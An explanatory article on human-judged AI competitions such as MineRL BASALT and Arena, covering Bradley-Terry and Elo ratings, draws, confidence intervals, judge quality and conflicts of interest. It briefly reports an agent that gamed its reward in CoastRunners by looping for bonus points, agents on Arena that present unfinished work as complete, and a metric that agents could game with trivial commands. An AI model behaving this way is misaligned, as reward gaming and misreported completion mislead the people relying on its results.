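# Human-judged AI competitions for tasks with no ground-truth score

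## How judges' choices become a ranking

In human-judged AI competitions, people (the judges) decide which of several AI systems (the entrants) did a task better, and organisers turn many of these decisions into a ranking. The format suits work whose quality nobody knows how to compute, such as building a pleasant house in the video game Minecraft, answering an open question or writing a song. Two well-known examples are MineRL BASALT, a Minecraft contest first held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, and Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a public website where visitors have, since 2023, entered their own prompts and compared the answers of two anonymous chatbots.

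### Tasks without a ground-truth score

A task has a ground-truth score when a program can work out from the result alone how good the result is. Chess has one, and so does a sum with a known answer. *MakeWaterfall*, one of the four tasks in BASALT, does not. According to AIcrowd's task page, the agent must "build a beautiful waterfall and then reposition itself to take a scenic picture", which it takes by throwing a snowball. A program could check that water now falls where none fell before, but it has no test for "beautiful". Entrants could exploit any substitute it computed. If it scored the height of the drop, for example, they would build tall, ugly columns of water.

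The contest proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent learned to raise its score by looping forever to collect bonus points, and never finished the race. The organisers therefore left out the reward function, the formula that normally scores an agent's behaviour, and asked people to watch two videos and pick the better attempt. Researchers still use the contest's waterfall task as a deliberately fuzzy goal. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) presents what is, to its researchers' knowledge, the first system to succeed at the task at all using only learned behaviour, without hand-written actions.

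Chat requests also need human judges. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the group that launched Arena, lists one user's request for a short scene from a novel in which a wicked lamia, a serpent-woman of Greek myth, coils around a wisecracking adventurer. A program can count the words in the scene and check the spelling, but readers have to judge whether the scene is any good.

### Marks or choices

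Asking judges which of two attempts is better avoids the differences in generosity that affect marks out of ten. One judge might give a seven to an attempt that another would give a five, so an average mark reflects both the quality of the attempt and the generosity of the judges who marked it.

How much it helps to have judges compare items instead of scoring them depends on the task. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 participants in each. Some participants, picked at random, said which of two items had the larger number, while the others gave each item a number. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices and counted the errors. For distances between cities, 46% of the converted choices were wrong, compared with 17% of the direct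 choices. For advertising taglines, the task most like a contest judged on taste, the error rates were 31% and 29%. Taglines have no correct answer, so those errors are disagreements between participants. Choosing was faster than giving numbers in all seven experiments.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on matters of taste. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by rating them from 1 to 5. On a measure where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between experts was 0.795 from comparisons and 0.697 from ratings, and the gap tended to be wider for more subjective qualities. Each expert made 3,060 comparisons but gave only 250 ratings, and that difference alone might make the rankings from comparisons more stable, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the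 numbers were equalised. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found comparisons quicker and more consistent than ratings, though with only eight participants.

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) makes a serious case for using judges' marks. It proves that even when judges use their scales in arbitrarily different ways, a method that uses the marks can beat any method that uses only the order. The proof assumes that each judge's marks match the order in which that judge would rank the items, and the paper concedes that hurried online workers may not manage this. The argument therefore supports using marks with a panel of patient reviewers, but not with a crowd of volunteers skimming videos or chatbot answers, and most contests rely on judges who are closer to the crowd.

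Pairwise comparisons rank the entries but don't measure how good any of them is, so if all ten waterfalls in a contest are bad, one of them still wins.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The obvious way to turn choices into a ranking is to count each entrant's share of wins. This goes wrong as soon as entrants face different opponents, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena, because a win over a weak system counts as much as a win over a strong one. The usual repair is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each entrant one positive number, its strength, and sets

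P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Here P(A beats B) is the chance that a judge prefers A's attempt to B's, and a and b are the strengths of A and B. An entrant twice as strong as its opponent wins two times in three. Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so doubling every strength doesn't change any of the chances.

Suppose judges have made 90 comparisons between three invented entrants, with no draws.

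| Pair | Judges' choices | What the fitted model expects |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 18, B 12 | A 20, B 10 |
| A and C | A 26, C 4 | A 24, C 6 |
| B and C | B 18, C 12 | B 20, C 10 |

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make these results most likely. Calculus shows that, at those strengths, every entrant's expected number of wins under the formula equals its actual number, which can be checked by hand. A has 44 wins, B has 30 and C has 16.

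The calculation starts with every strength set to 1. To update A's strength, the number of comparisons with each opponent is divided by the sum of the two strengths, and the results are added: 30/2 + 30/2 = 30. Dividing A's 44 wins by that total gives a new strength of 1.47. The same calculation gives 1.00 for B and 0.53 for C. Repeating it with these values gives 1.62, 0.95 and 0.46. With further rounds, the strengths approach the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. At that ratio, A's expected wins are 30 × 4/6 = 20 against B and 30 × 4/5 = 24 against C, which add up to A's actual total of 44.

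The fit matches every total but none of the three individual results. It has only two ratios to adjust, so it cannot match all three results exactly.

Judges then compare a fourth entrant, D, only with C, and prefer D 20 times out of 30. D has a higher share of wins than B (67% against 50%), but the model gives both a strength of 2 because it accounts for D having met only the weakest opponent.

### From strengths to points

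Leaderboards rarely print strengths. They take the base-10 logarithm, multiply it by 400 and add a constant such as 1000, which puts the numbers in the range of chess ratings. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call the rescaling "purely cosmetic". If C sits at 1000, then B has 1120 points and A has 1241. For a gap of d points, the stronger entrant's expected win rate is

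1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 100 points therefore means a 64% win rate, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. A 58% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 points.

Converting rating gaps into win rates is useful whenever a leaderboard makes news. In December 2023, LMSYS listed GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and Claude 2.1 at 1118. With that 99-point lead, GPT-4-Turbo would still lose about 36 of every 100 comparisons between the two. Tulu-2-DPO-70B ranked above Yi-34B-Chat by 1105 points to 1102, which gives it a win rate of 50.4%, so the two were almost evenly matched.

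### Elo and TrueSkill

Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system. Elo uses the same curve but adjusts the ratings after each result instead of fitting all the results at once. The new rating is the old one plus K × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and K sets the size of the adjustment.

The order of results therefore affects the ratings. Suppose K = 32 and two entrants, A and B, both start at 1000 and beat each other once. If A wins first, A rises to 1016 and B drops to 984. B's win is then slightly unexpected and earns slightly more than 16 points, so B finishes at 1001.5 and A at 998.5. If B wins first, A finishes ahead, whereas the Bradley-Terry model rates them equally in either order.

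Elo gives extra weight to recent games, which makes sense for chess players because they improve and decline. LMSYS said it dropped Elo because most chatbots do not change after release and Arena has the full record of votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Leaderboard Hacking* that people sometimes still call Arena's scores Elo scores, although the current software fits a Bradley-Terry model. They add that this model implicitly ranks by the Borda count, a voting rule based on how often voters prefer a candidate to the others.

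TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft researchers designed for matching players on Xbox Live, keeps a mean and a standard deviation for each entrant. The mean is the estimate of the entrant's skill, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty of that estimate. TrueSkill assumes that each performance varies randomly around the entrant's skill and that the better performance wins. One result changes a newcomer's estimate a lot if its uncertainty is large, but barely changes the estimate for an opponent with a long record. Like Elo, TrueSkill processes results one at a time, in order.

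The uncertainty in entrants' scores helps organisers who pay for every comparison choose the most informative one to run next. The BASALT organisers planned to do this in their proposal. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contest kept a separate TrueSkill score for each task and needed thousands of comparisons to reach a reasonably stable ranking, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.7 for each entrant.

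The choice of rating method makes a fairly small difference. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well several systems predicted each next vote in three sets of Arena data. TrueSkill and an updating version of Bradley-Terry performed about equally well, and Elo trailed by a median of 3.6 percentage points.

### Draws

Draws made up roughly 30–40% of the votes in all three datasets that Tang and colleagues studied, but the basic Bradley-Terry formula handles only wins and losses. LMSYS counted a draw as half a win and half a loss, so a 64% win rate could mean 47 wins, 34 draws and 19 losses in 100 votes. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls this half-win rule a heuristic, and *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings did poorly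 when a large fraction of comparisons ended in draws.

A more principled option is Davidson's 1970 model, in which the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a draw are in the ratio a : b : ν√(ab), where a and b are the strengths of A and B. The organisers estimate ν, which sets how common draws are, from the data. A draw is most likely when A and B are equally strong.

Tang and colleagues doubt that a draw is evidence that two entrants are equally strong. Leaving draws out of the rating updates improved their predictions by 0.5–3% on average, depending on the rating system. The easiest prompts were 37% more likely than average to end in a draw, and closeness in rating hardly mattered. The point about easy prompts is convincing, since two very unequal chatbots will tie if asked for the capital of France. The finding about closeness is weaker than it looks, because Davidson's model also predicts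 almost no effect except in lopsided pairs. If equal entrants draw a third of the time under that model, a pair in which one is twice as strong still draws 32% of the time.

### Confidence intervals

A score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and a confidence interval shows how far off it might be. One way to get the interval is the bootstrap, in which the organisers draw a new set of votes at random from the real set, with repeats allowed, recalculate the scores, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting scores is the 95% interval. LMArena has replaced the bootstrap with a faster, direct formula.

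In the invented table, A leads B by 120 points. With only 90 comparisons, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of about ±111 points for that lead, so A's true win rate against B could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 79%.

Because the scores are uncertain, the ranks are too, so Arena now prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, running from the entrant's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of entrants whose whole score interval lies above its own. The worst also counts the entrants whose intervals overlap its own. Arena counts two entrants as tied if their spreads overlap.

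The interval accounts only for chance in which votes were collected. If judges reliably prefer longer answers, more votes will narrow the interval, but the score will still partly measure length.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The model gives each entrant a single strength. If judges prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C, by at least as wide a margin as in either of the other pairs. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that no set of strengths can describe such a cycle. Fifty entrants form 1,225 pairs, and the model describes them all with only 49 free numbers. It also assumes that an entrant's strength is the same for every judge, prompt and date. But a system can change over time. LMSYS had been ranking two versions of GPT-4 as one system, and when it separated them, it found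 them 49 points apart.

Judgements also have to be independent. Two hundred votes from one person with fixed tastes carry less information than one vote each from two hundred people, but both count the same in the formula. The strength of the entrants must not affect which ones are compared.

Publishing only selected results can also inflate scores. If a company enters ten versions of a system and publishes only the highest score, that score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues show that its expected value is higher than that of a single entry, even if all ten versions are equally good.

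Finally, a chain of comparisons must link any two entrants. Zhao and colleagues compared paintings only within a genre, so however many choices they collected, they still needed ratings to determine whether the best landscape was better than the best flower painting. An entrant that has never lost causes a related failure, because its best-fitting strength is infinite.

### Four views on running a contest

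Organisers who share this arithmetic disagree about who should judge, and on what. Some let anyone judge, using their own prompts, and rely on large numbers and real use to make the result meaningful. Others set the same tasks for every entrant and recruit and instruct the judges themselves, as BASALT did. A third group doesn't trust crowds or briefly trained workers to judge work that takes skill to assess, and gives it to experts with written criteria. A fourth group argues that a contest should publish several rankings, because if judges disagree about what they want, a single strength for each entrant averages away differences that readers need to know about.

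## The case for open public voting

Arena is the main working example of a contest in which anyone can set the task and judge the result. A few students at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in spring 2023. It is now a large company, but the basic format hasn't changed.

### Fresh prompts and unpaid voters

Ordinary benchmarks put the same questions to every system and check the answers against a key. In *Chatbot Arena*, the 2024 paper that set out the project's design, Wei-Lin Chiang, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues at LMSYS objected that such questions are not open-ended, that they can end up in developers' training data, and that for many hard tasks nobody can write a key.

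Arena has no fixed list of questions that could leak. LMArena, as the company was then called, said that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so systems "can't memorize a test". The company also claims that developers cannot prepare a system for the prompts it will face, however many versions they try.

That second claim is too strong, because a developer can't know next month's prompts but can learn what voters like. In October 2026 Arena described training image generators on five million of its own votes, combined with written criteria. The training lifted one generator, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on the live text-to-image board. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the votes measure. If people vote for better work, training on votes produces better work, and LMArena calls helping developers suit millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". If voters favor something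 other than quality, the same training exploits that preference.

Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted, while an outsider reading the same prompt has to guess. Arena doesn't pay them, and LMArena argues that their votes therefore come from real interest and that the crowd includes specialists "you can't hire through labeling firms". Voters have no incentive to rush, as workers paid per judgement might, but they also have no incentive to check the answers.

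Large numbers of voters also keep any one person's taste from dominating. By January 2024, LMSYS had 243,329 conversations with votes from 90,051 people, an average of 2.7 each. LMSYS compared this with a well-known preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which 143 people had produced 338,704 conversations, or nearly 2,400 each. Arena's data therefore come much closer to the independent votes that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

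The weakest part of the case is the claim that public votes reflect real use. LMSYS expected most of its users to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest chatbots, and acknowledged that a chat website may not reflect how people use the same systems at work. Conversations averaged only 1.3 turns, so most ended after one question. LMSYS also said that its votes measure helpfulness and overlook safety.

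The mix of prompts greatly affects how far apart two models appear. LMSYS sorted the prompts into 600 topics, none larger than about 1% of the total, and ran GPT-4 against the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another chatbot as judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. On the usual rating scale, those are gaps of nearly 600 points and about 20, so a crowd that mostly asked for film recommendations would have rated the two models almost equal.

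### One battle, from prompt to score

When a visitor asks Arena for, say, a toast for a sister's wedding, the site starts what it calls a battle by drawing two entrants. Arena's published policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least one of the two to be available to the public, and at least 20% of battles to be between public entrants only. Each public entrant usually has the same chance of appearing, except that the site shows new and leading ones more often.

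The two toasts appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B", and the visitor can ask both for changes before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena's voters, lists four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Only the last button records anything about absolute quality.

Voters see the chatbots' names only after voting, so a famous brand can't sway the vote. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast after the names appear don't count, and that the site draws a new pair of chatbots after every vote, even within the same conversation. Chatbots sometimes reveal their identity, so LMSYS also used a keyword filter to remove conversations that named an entrant or its maker.

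Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model to this vote and all the others. The model now includes style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. An entrant needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before Arena lists it. Since July 2026, Arena has also shown machine-estimated scores while the human votes build up.

The developer of a public entrant can't stop Arena from testing it, and Arena publishes the score however bad it is. The rules are looser for unreleased entrants, which compete under code names. Arena sends their results privately to the developer, who may withdraw them, so a company can test many private variants before releasing one. If the company releases a variant it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

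### Choosing which entrants meet

The original design chose pairs by a formula. It gave each pair a chance of appearing in proportion to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n+1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has and v measures how much its results vary. The first term is the current uncertainty about the pair's win rate and the second is the uncertainty after one more vote, so the difference is how much that vote would reduce the uncertainty. With equal v, a pair with 25 votes comes up about eight times as often as a pair with 100. Closely matched pairs also come up more often, because their results are harder to predict.

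Some pairs of models appear much more often than others, which would distort the scores if every vote counted equally. LMSYS therefore divided each vote's weight by its pair's chance of appearing. If one pair appears in 10% of battles and another in 1%, a vote on the second counts ten times as much.

In a simulation built from 213,576 real votes, the formula only slightly reduced the number of votes needed to estimate the leaderboard scores. Choosing pairs at random took 5% more votes to reach the same precision. The formula helped more with the table of win rates between pairs, for which random choice took 54% more votes.

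Arena's current policy of giving pairs mostly equal chances of being matched therefore loses little, and the company still reweights the votes. It says reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever those chances are. But LMSYS's derivation assumes that every pair has some chance of being matched, and Arena retires old entrants, which are then never matched with new ones. Reweighting also can't correct for who chooses to visit or what they ask.

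### Does the crowd agree with experts?

To test the quality of the votes, LMSYS randomly selected 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo faced one of two weaker chatbots. Two experts, both Berkeley graduate students, judged the answers again without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

The crowd agreed with the experts 73–83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79–90% of the time. LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality. It attributed most of the experts' disagreements to prompts with no right answer, and most of the crowd's extra disagreement to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

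These percentages are inflated because GPT-4-Turbo was the much stronger system and all the judges usually picked it. Two people who each picked it at random 90% of the time would agree 82% of the time. The paper gives each judge's win rate for GPT-4-Turbo, which allows a rough correction. The last column of the table shows how often the judges would have agreed, leaving draws aside, if each had picked GPT-4-Turbo at random at their actual rate.

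| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges | Agreed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | Crowd and expert 1 | 73% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13b | Crowd and expert 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13b | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79% | 76% |

Counting draws as a separate answer would lower the chance figures, so the correction is probably too harsh. Even so, the crowd's agreement with experts on individual battles looks modest, and in one row it is no better than chance. The experts' results in the last row also look unimpressive.

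A ranking can tolerate some wrong votes because the votes need to be right only on average. Against Llama-2-13b, the crowd preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time and the experts 87% and 89%. Those rates correspond to a rating lead of about 250 points for the crowd and about 330 and 370 for the experts. Careless votes that affect every entrant equally shrink the gaps but don't change the underlying order, so more votes can recover it. Errors that favour particular entrants, such as missing factual mistakes mostly when an answer sounds confident, are more serious because extra votes don't remove them.

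The test also used unevenly matched pairs, whereas today's leading models are closely matched. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the software and IT category of Arena's text leaderboard with 1,549 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,548 (Arena, 2026). The fifteenth-ranked model had 1,527, so the leader should beat it only about 53% of the time. A small bias shared among voters could reorder all fifteen.

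### The present scale

That view showed 3,086,586 votes and 427 entrants, though it is unclear whether the votes cover only software and IT prompts or the whole text board. Arena runs separate boards for text, search, images that users upload, documents, web development, image generation and editing, and video. This partly answers the objection that a single score depends on the mix of prompts.

Totals for the whole site are less certain, but in September 2025 LMArena reported more than 250 million conversations to date, with over 3 million users and 2 million votes a month. If these figures are accurate, there are about two votes for every three users, so many users don't vote in a given month, and those who do are self-selected.

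LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (January 2026) reports 50 million votes since May 2025. That averages about 6 million a month, which is possible if use grew very fast, as the company says it did. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) gives a total of just over 10 million evaluations in June 2026, which is too low if LMArena's earlier figure is right.

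The most recent audience figure is from October 2026, when the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported Arena's statement that its site attracts tens of millions of visitors a month (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). This figure counts visitors rather than votes, which matter more for the ranking.

### Ranking agents without battles

Pairwise voting works badly for agents, which are chatbots that use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. The median coding task for Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting takes an hour and costs $33, and few people would sit through two such attempts to compare them.

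For its agent board, Arena therefore gives each session one entrant at random and records how the session goes. At launch it combined five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success or a failure
- whether the user's messages held more praise than complaint
- whether the agent fixed a mistake when the user pointed it out
- how many further commands it needed to recover from a command-line error
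- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

An entrant's score on each signal is its average result minus the average for an entrant picked at random. If users approve 66% of one agent's tasks and 60% of tasks overall, that agent scores +6 points. Random assignment makes this a proper experiment because every entrant gets about the same share of easy tasks and generous users. Arena then averages each entrant's scores across the signals.

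These sessions look more like real work than the early chats did. In one week, people gave the agents 160,480 tasks and downloaded the results more than 50,000 times, which suggests they were not just testing the agents.

However, some of the signals are computed substitutes for quality, which human judging was supposed to avoid. Under the launch definition, an agent has recovered from an error as soon as a later command works, so it could score well by running something trivial. Users' approval is also an imperfect signal, since Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete.

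The choice of signals also affects who wins. On 22 November 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 1,064,228 sessions and 69 entrants. It showed four signals and no longer listed the one for nonexistent tools. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points, but on task completion alone it was second, 8 points behind the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its lead comes from the other signals, so someone who cares only about task completion might reasonably choose Sonnet.

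### The companies that pay

Arena earned nothing for its first two and a half years. It incorporated in April 2025, and that September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that shows developers and other businesses how systems perform with Arena's users. Constantin reported that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. That figure projects recent sales over a full year, and Arena's chief executive acknowledged that the income depends on use and isn't recurring. In October 2026 the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

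Arena's customers include the companies it ranks. They pay by the volume of battles, according to Sacra's investment-research profile, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, so Arena has a reason to keep its largest customers happy. A high rank is valuable publicity for these companies, and Hind (2025) argues in *Gaming the Arena* that the desire for viral attention drives the spread of such contests.

When it launched the service, LMArena promised to evaluate every entrant by the same method, "with no preferential treatment" and regardless of commercial interest. It also promised to keep a sizeable share of battles for public and open-source systems, to go on publishing key data, and to price the service flexibly for nonprofits. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers the charge that large laboratories get more private tests by saying that any developer may submit as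 many versions as capacity allows, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more.

Arena has published its ranking code, and its rule against stopping a public entrant's test removes one obvious favour it could sell. Arena says anyone can audit the leaderboard using the data it releases, but it releases only a fraction of the votes. An outsider can confirm that the code turns those votes into sensible scores, but can't confirm the published ranking, which is calculated from all the votes.

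A bigger problem remains even if nobody tampers with the scores. Arena sells developers detailed information about what its voters like, and the same voters then rank what the developers build. A company that buys more of this information should rise in the rankings. Arena would say that the company's systems have become better for users, but again, this is convincing only if votes track quality.

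### Other open arenas

Design Arena, a rival contest for design work, has the same conflict of interest, because its main paying customers are the laboratories whose products it ranks, according to Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest*. Yupp, which let people compare answers from more than 500 systems, closed in March 2026.

Other projects have kept blind voting but drawn voters from a narrower group. *DSArena* (2026), which asks users to compare whole data-analysis reports, describes two predecessors. SciArena collects votes on literature-based answers to scientific questions, and Copilot Arena shows programmers two code completions as they work in their editor. Copilot Arena has the better claim to measure real use, because its voters need the code for their own work.

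## The case for fixed tasks and recruited judges

Organisers who want more control than Arena has can set the same tasks for every entrant and recruit people to judge the results. MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) did this in 2021 and 2022. Its entrants are long out of date, but the organisers published their rules, their scores and all the 2022 judgements, so outsiders can check its ranking far more closely than Arena's.

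### Four tasks and no reward function

Contests for game-playing agents usually give them a reward function. Shah and colleagues argued in their proposal that a reward function is only evidence of what its designer wants, but that an agent treats it as a complete definition of good behaviour, even in situations the designer never imagined. They hoped to encourage agents that learn from people instead, for example by imitating recorded play or by asking a person which of two attempts is better.

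They also thought ordinary games were a poor test of such agents, because playing a game often reveals its goal. In many Atari games a bad player soon dies or gets stuck, so agents driven only by curiosity still score well without seeing the score. But a player who starts in a Minecraft village can't tell from the game that they should build a house.

The organisers therefore described four tasks in plain English and gave the same descriptions to entrants and judges. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reprints the 2022 descriptions, and the table gives shortened versions.

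| Task | What the agent must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| *FindCave* | Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and stop inside it | 3 minutes |
| *MakeWaterfall* | Build a beautiful waterfall and stop where there is a scenic view of it | 5 minutes |
| *CreateVillageAnimalPen* | Next to a village house, fence in at least two animals of one kind, with a gate, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
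| *BuildVillageHouse* | Build a new house in the style of the village, without harming the village, and show it from all sides | 12 minutes |

BASALT teams could use almost any method, including hand-written instructions. They couldn't read the state of the world out of the game's code, since nobody can do that in real life, and they had to stay within limits on computing and human feedback. The sister contest, MineRL Diamond, had a computable score and restricted teams' methods to stop them from building in their own knowledge of the game. BASALT's organisers considered any method that does the task to be progress, and hardly anyone asked them to clarify the rules. This is an advantage of human judging, because organisers have less to police if the score itself is hard to cheat.

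### From two videos to a score

Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed, so the same seed gives the same landscape. The organisers ran every entrant on a fixed set of seeds and recorded the attempts. Judges always compared two attempts at the same task from the same seed, and could call a draw. Using the same seed matters most in *FindCave*, where an agent that starts beside a cave has very little to do. TrueSkill then computed a rating for each entrant on each task from these comparisons.

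The organisers also checked how the leading agents were trained. A team could break the rules during training and then submit code that appeared to follow them. To catch this, the organisers read the finalists' training code and ran it again, using up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback. They then compared each retrained agent with the one the team had submitted. In 2021 the agents matched closely enough that the organisers disqualified nobody. The operators of a public arena cannot make this check if they receive only an entrant's answers.

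Shah and colleagues accepted that recruited judges might overlook important qualities or give weight to irrelevant ones. They didn't see this as a major problem for the contest, because teams should be trying to please the judges anyway. They added that in real applications, somebody would have to make sure that the judges' opinions match actual value.

### One waterfall decides the 2021 contest

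About 300 people registered for the first contest, and ten teams entered all four tasks. The judges were a small pool of hired contractors. Shah and colleagues thank eight people by first name for the comparisons that decided the result. According to Milani and colleagues, the contractors called a draw in 80% of comparisons.

To name an overall winner, the organisers had to combine four ratings into one score. For each task they replaced an entrant's TrueSkill rating x with

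(x − mean) / max(sd, 1)

where the mean and the standard deviation (sd) are those of all the entrants' ratings on that task. They then averaged the four results. Subtracting the mean gives an average entrant 0 on every task. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a task with widely spread ratings from swamping the others. But if all the entrants perform alike, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns tiny differences into large ones. The organisers therefore never divided by less than 1.

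The table shows the top four teams. The last column leaves out the waterfall task and averages the other three.

| Team | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average | Without waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| mina | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

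KAIROS won because of its performance on the waterfall task. It did worse than average at finding caves and building houses, and without the waterfall task it would have come fourth, far behind obsidian.

The minimum of 1 also affected the result. The organisers had originally proposed dividing by the standard deviation however small it was. Applying that rule to the published scores puts obsidian first with about 1.28 and KAIROS fourth with about 0.48. It would have been a bad rule, though, because the house scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.09, and mina would have gained nearly two points for houses that judges could hardly tell from anyone else's. The minimum prevented this, but the waterfall scores still varied about eleven times as much as the house scores and had far more influence on the average, even though the organisers wanted to prevent any one task from unduly influencing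 the result.

KAIROS's lead was in any case too small to trust. Each TrueSkill rating typically has a standard deviation of 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the gap between two teams' averages has a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5, at least seven times KAIROS's lead of 0.06. Shah and colleagues say a second round of judging could plausibly have reordered the top three. They call the gap between these three and everyone else large, but by the estimate above, the half point between third and fourth place is only a little more than one standard deviation.

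Each of the top three did best on a different task, and the organisers took this as a sign that the tasks test different abilities. That seems right, but it also means the overall ranking depends on how much each ability should count, and more comparisons can't settle that.

### The leaderboard that misled the teams

Paid judging cost about $100 per submission, so the organisers saved it for the end. During the contest they ran a public leaderboard where anyone could compare agents, and teams had to judge other entrants' agents each time they resubmitted. The final ranking was completely different from the public leaderboard's. Shah and colleagues explain that the public leaderboard never had enough comparisons to be reliable, so the mismatch is weak evidence about public voting at Arena's scale. The unreliable leaderboard did hurt the teams, who had no other ranking they could use to check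 whether a change had helped.

For 2022 the organisers dropped public judging during the contest. According to the rules on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* page, an organiser watched one recording of each submission and graded it from 1 (an agent acting at random) to 5 (human level). These grades gave teams a rough idea of their position but did not affect the final ranking.

### Judges who had to explain themselves

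The second contest attracted 63 teams, and its organisers replaced the contractors with 65 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers needed more than 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate above 99%, and they had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge. They also had to give a written reason for every choice.

The organisers read the judges' written reasons to find careless judges. Some workers had pasted the same text repeatedly or written something irrelevant. The organisers removed 417 answers (12%) and kept 3,049. They say the written reasons helped substantially and recommend them for future contests. Reading the reasons can identify people who aren't paying attention, but not an attentive judge with odd priorities. It may also work less well now that a careless worker can ask a chatbot for a plausible reason.

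The pool of workers was still small next to Arena's. The 65 workers gave an average of 47 answers each, but about ten of them gave more than 100 each and so supplied at least a third of the data. The busiest worker gave 10% of the answers. The organisers considered this a healthy spread, and it is healthier than relying on a handful of contractors, but one worker's taste could still affect close results.

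Draws fell from 80% to between 28% and 44%, depending on the task:

| Task | Answers | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| *FindCave* | 722 | 28% |
| *MakeWaterfall* | 682 | 31% |
| *CreateVillageAnimalPen* | 914 | 44% |
| *BuildVillageHouse* | 731 | 44% |

The organisers collected extra answers for the pen and the house because so many judgements there were draws. They were pleased with the overall fall in draws, but warn that the change of workforce may explain it. The fall could also have at least two other causes. The 2022 agents were better, since every team could start from VPT, an OpenAI model that already knew how to move around in Minecraft. The comparisons also included two expert human players and an agent that pressed buttons at random. None of these appears on the 2021 leaderboard, and a judge should rarely have trouble telling the experts or the random agent from an ordinary entrant. The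 figures therefore don't show that Mechanical Turk workers see differences that contractors miss.

Including the humans and the random agent was one of the best ideas in the contest, because their scores give some idea of how good the winner was. The two humans averaged 2.43 and 2.17. The winning team, GoUp, averaged 0.73, second-placed UniTeam 0.13, the organisers' baseline agent −0.32 and the random agent −1.35. No AI agent scored above 1.21 on any task, and neither human scored below 1.94, so even the winner was far from human level.

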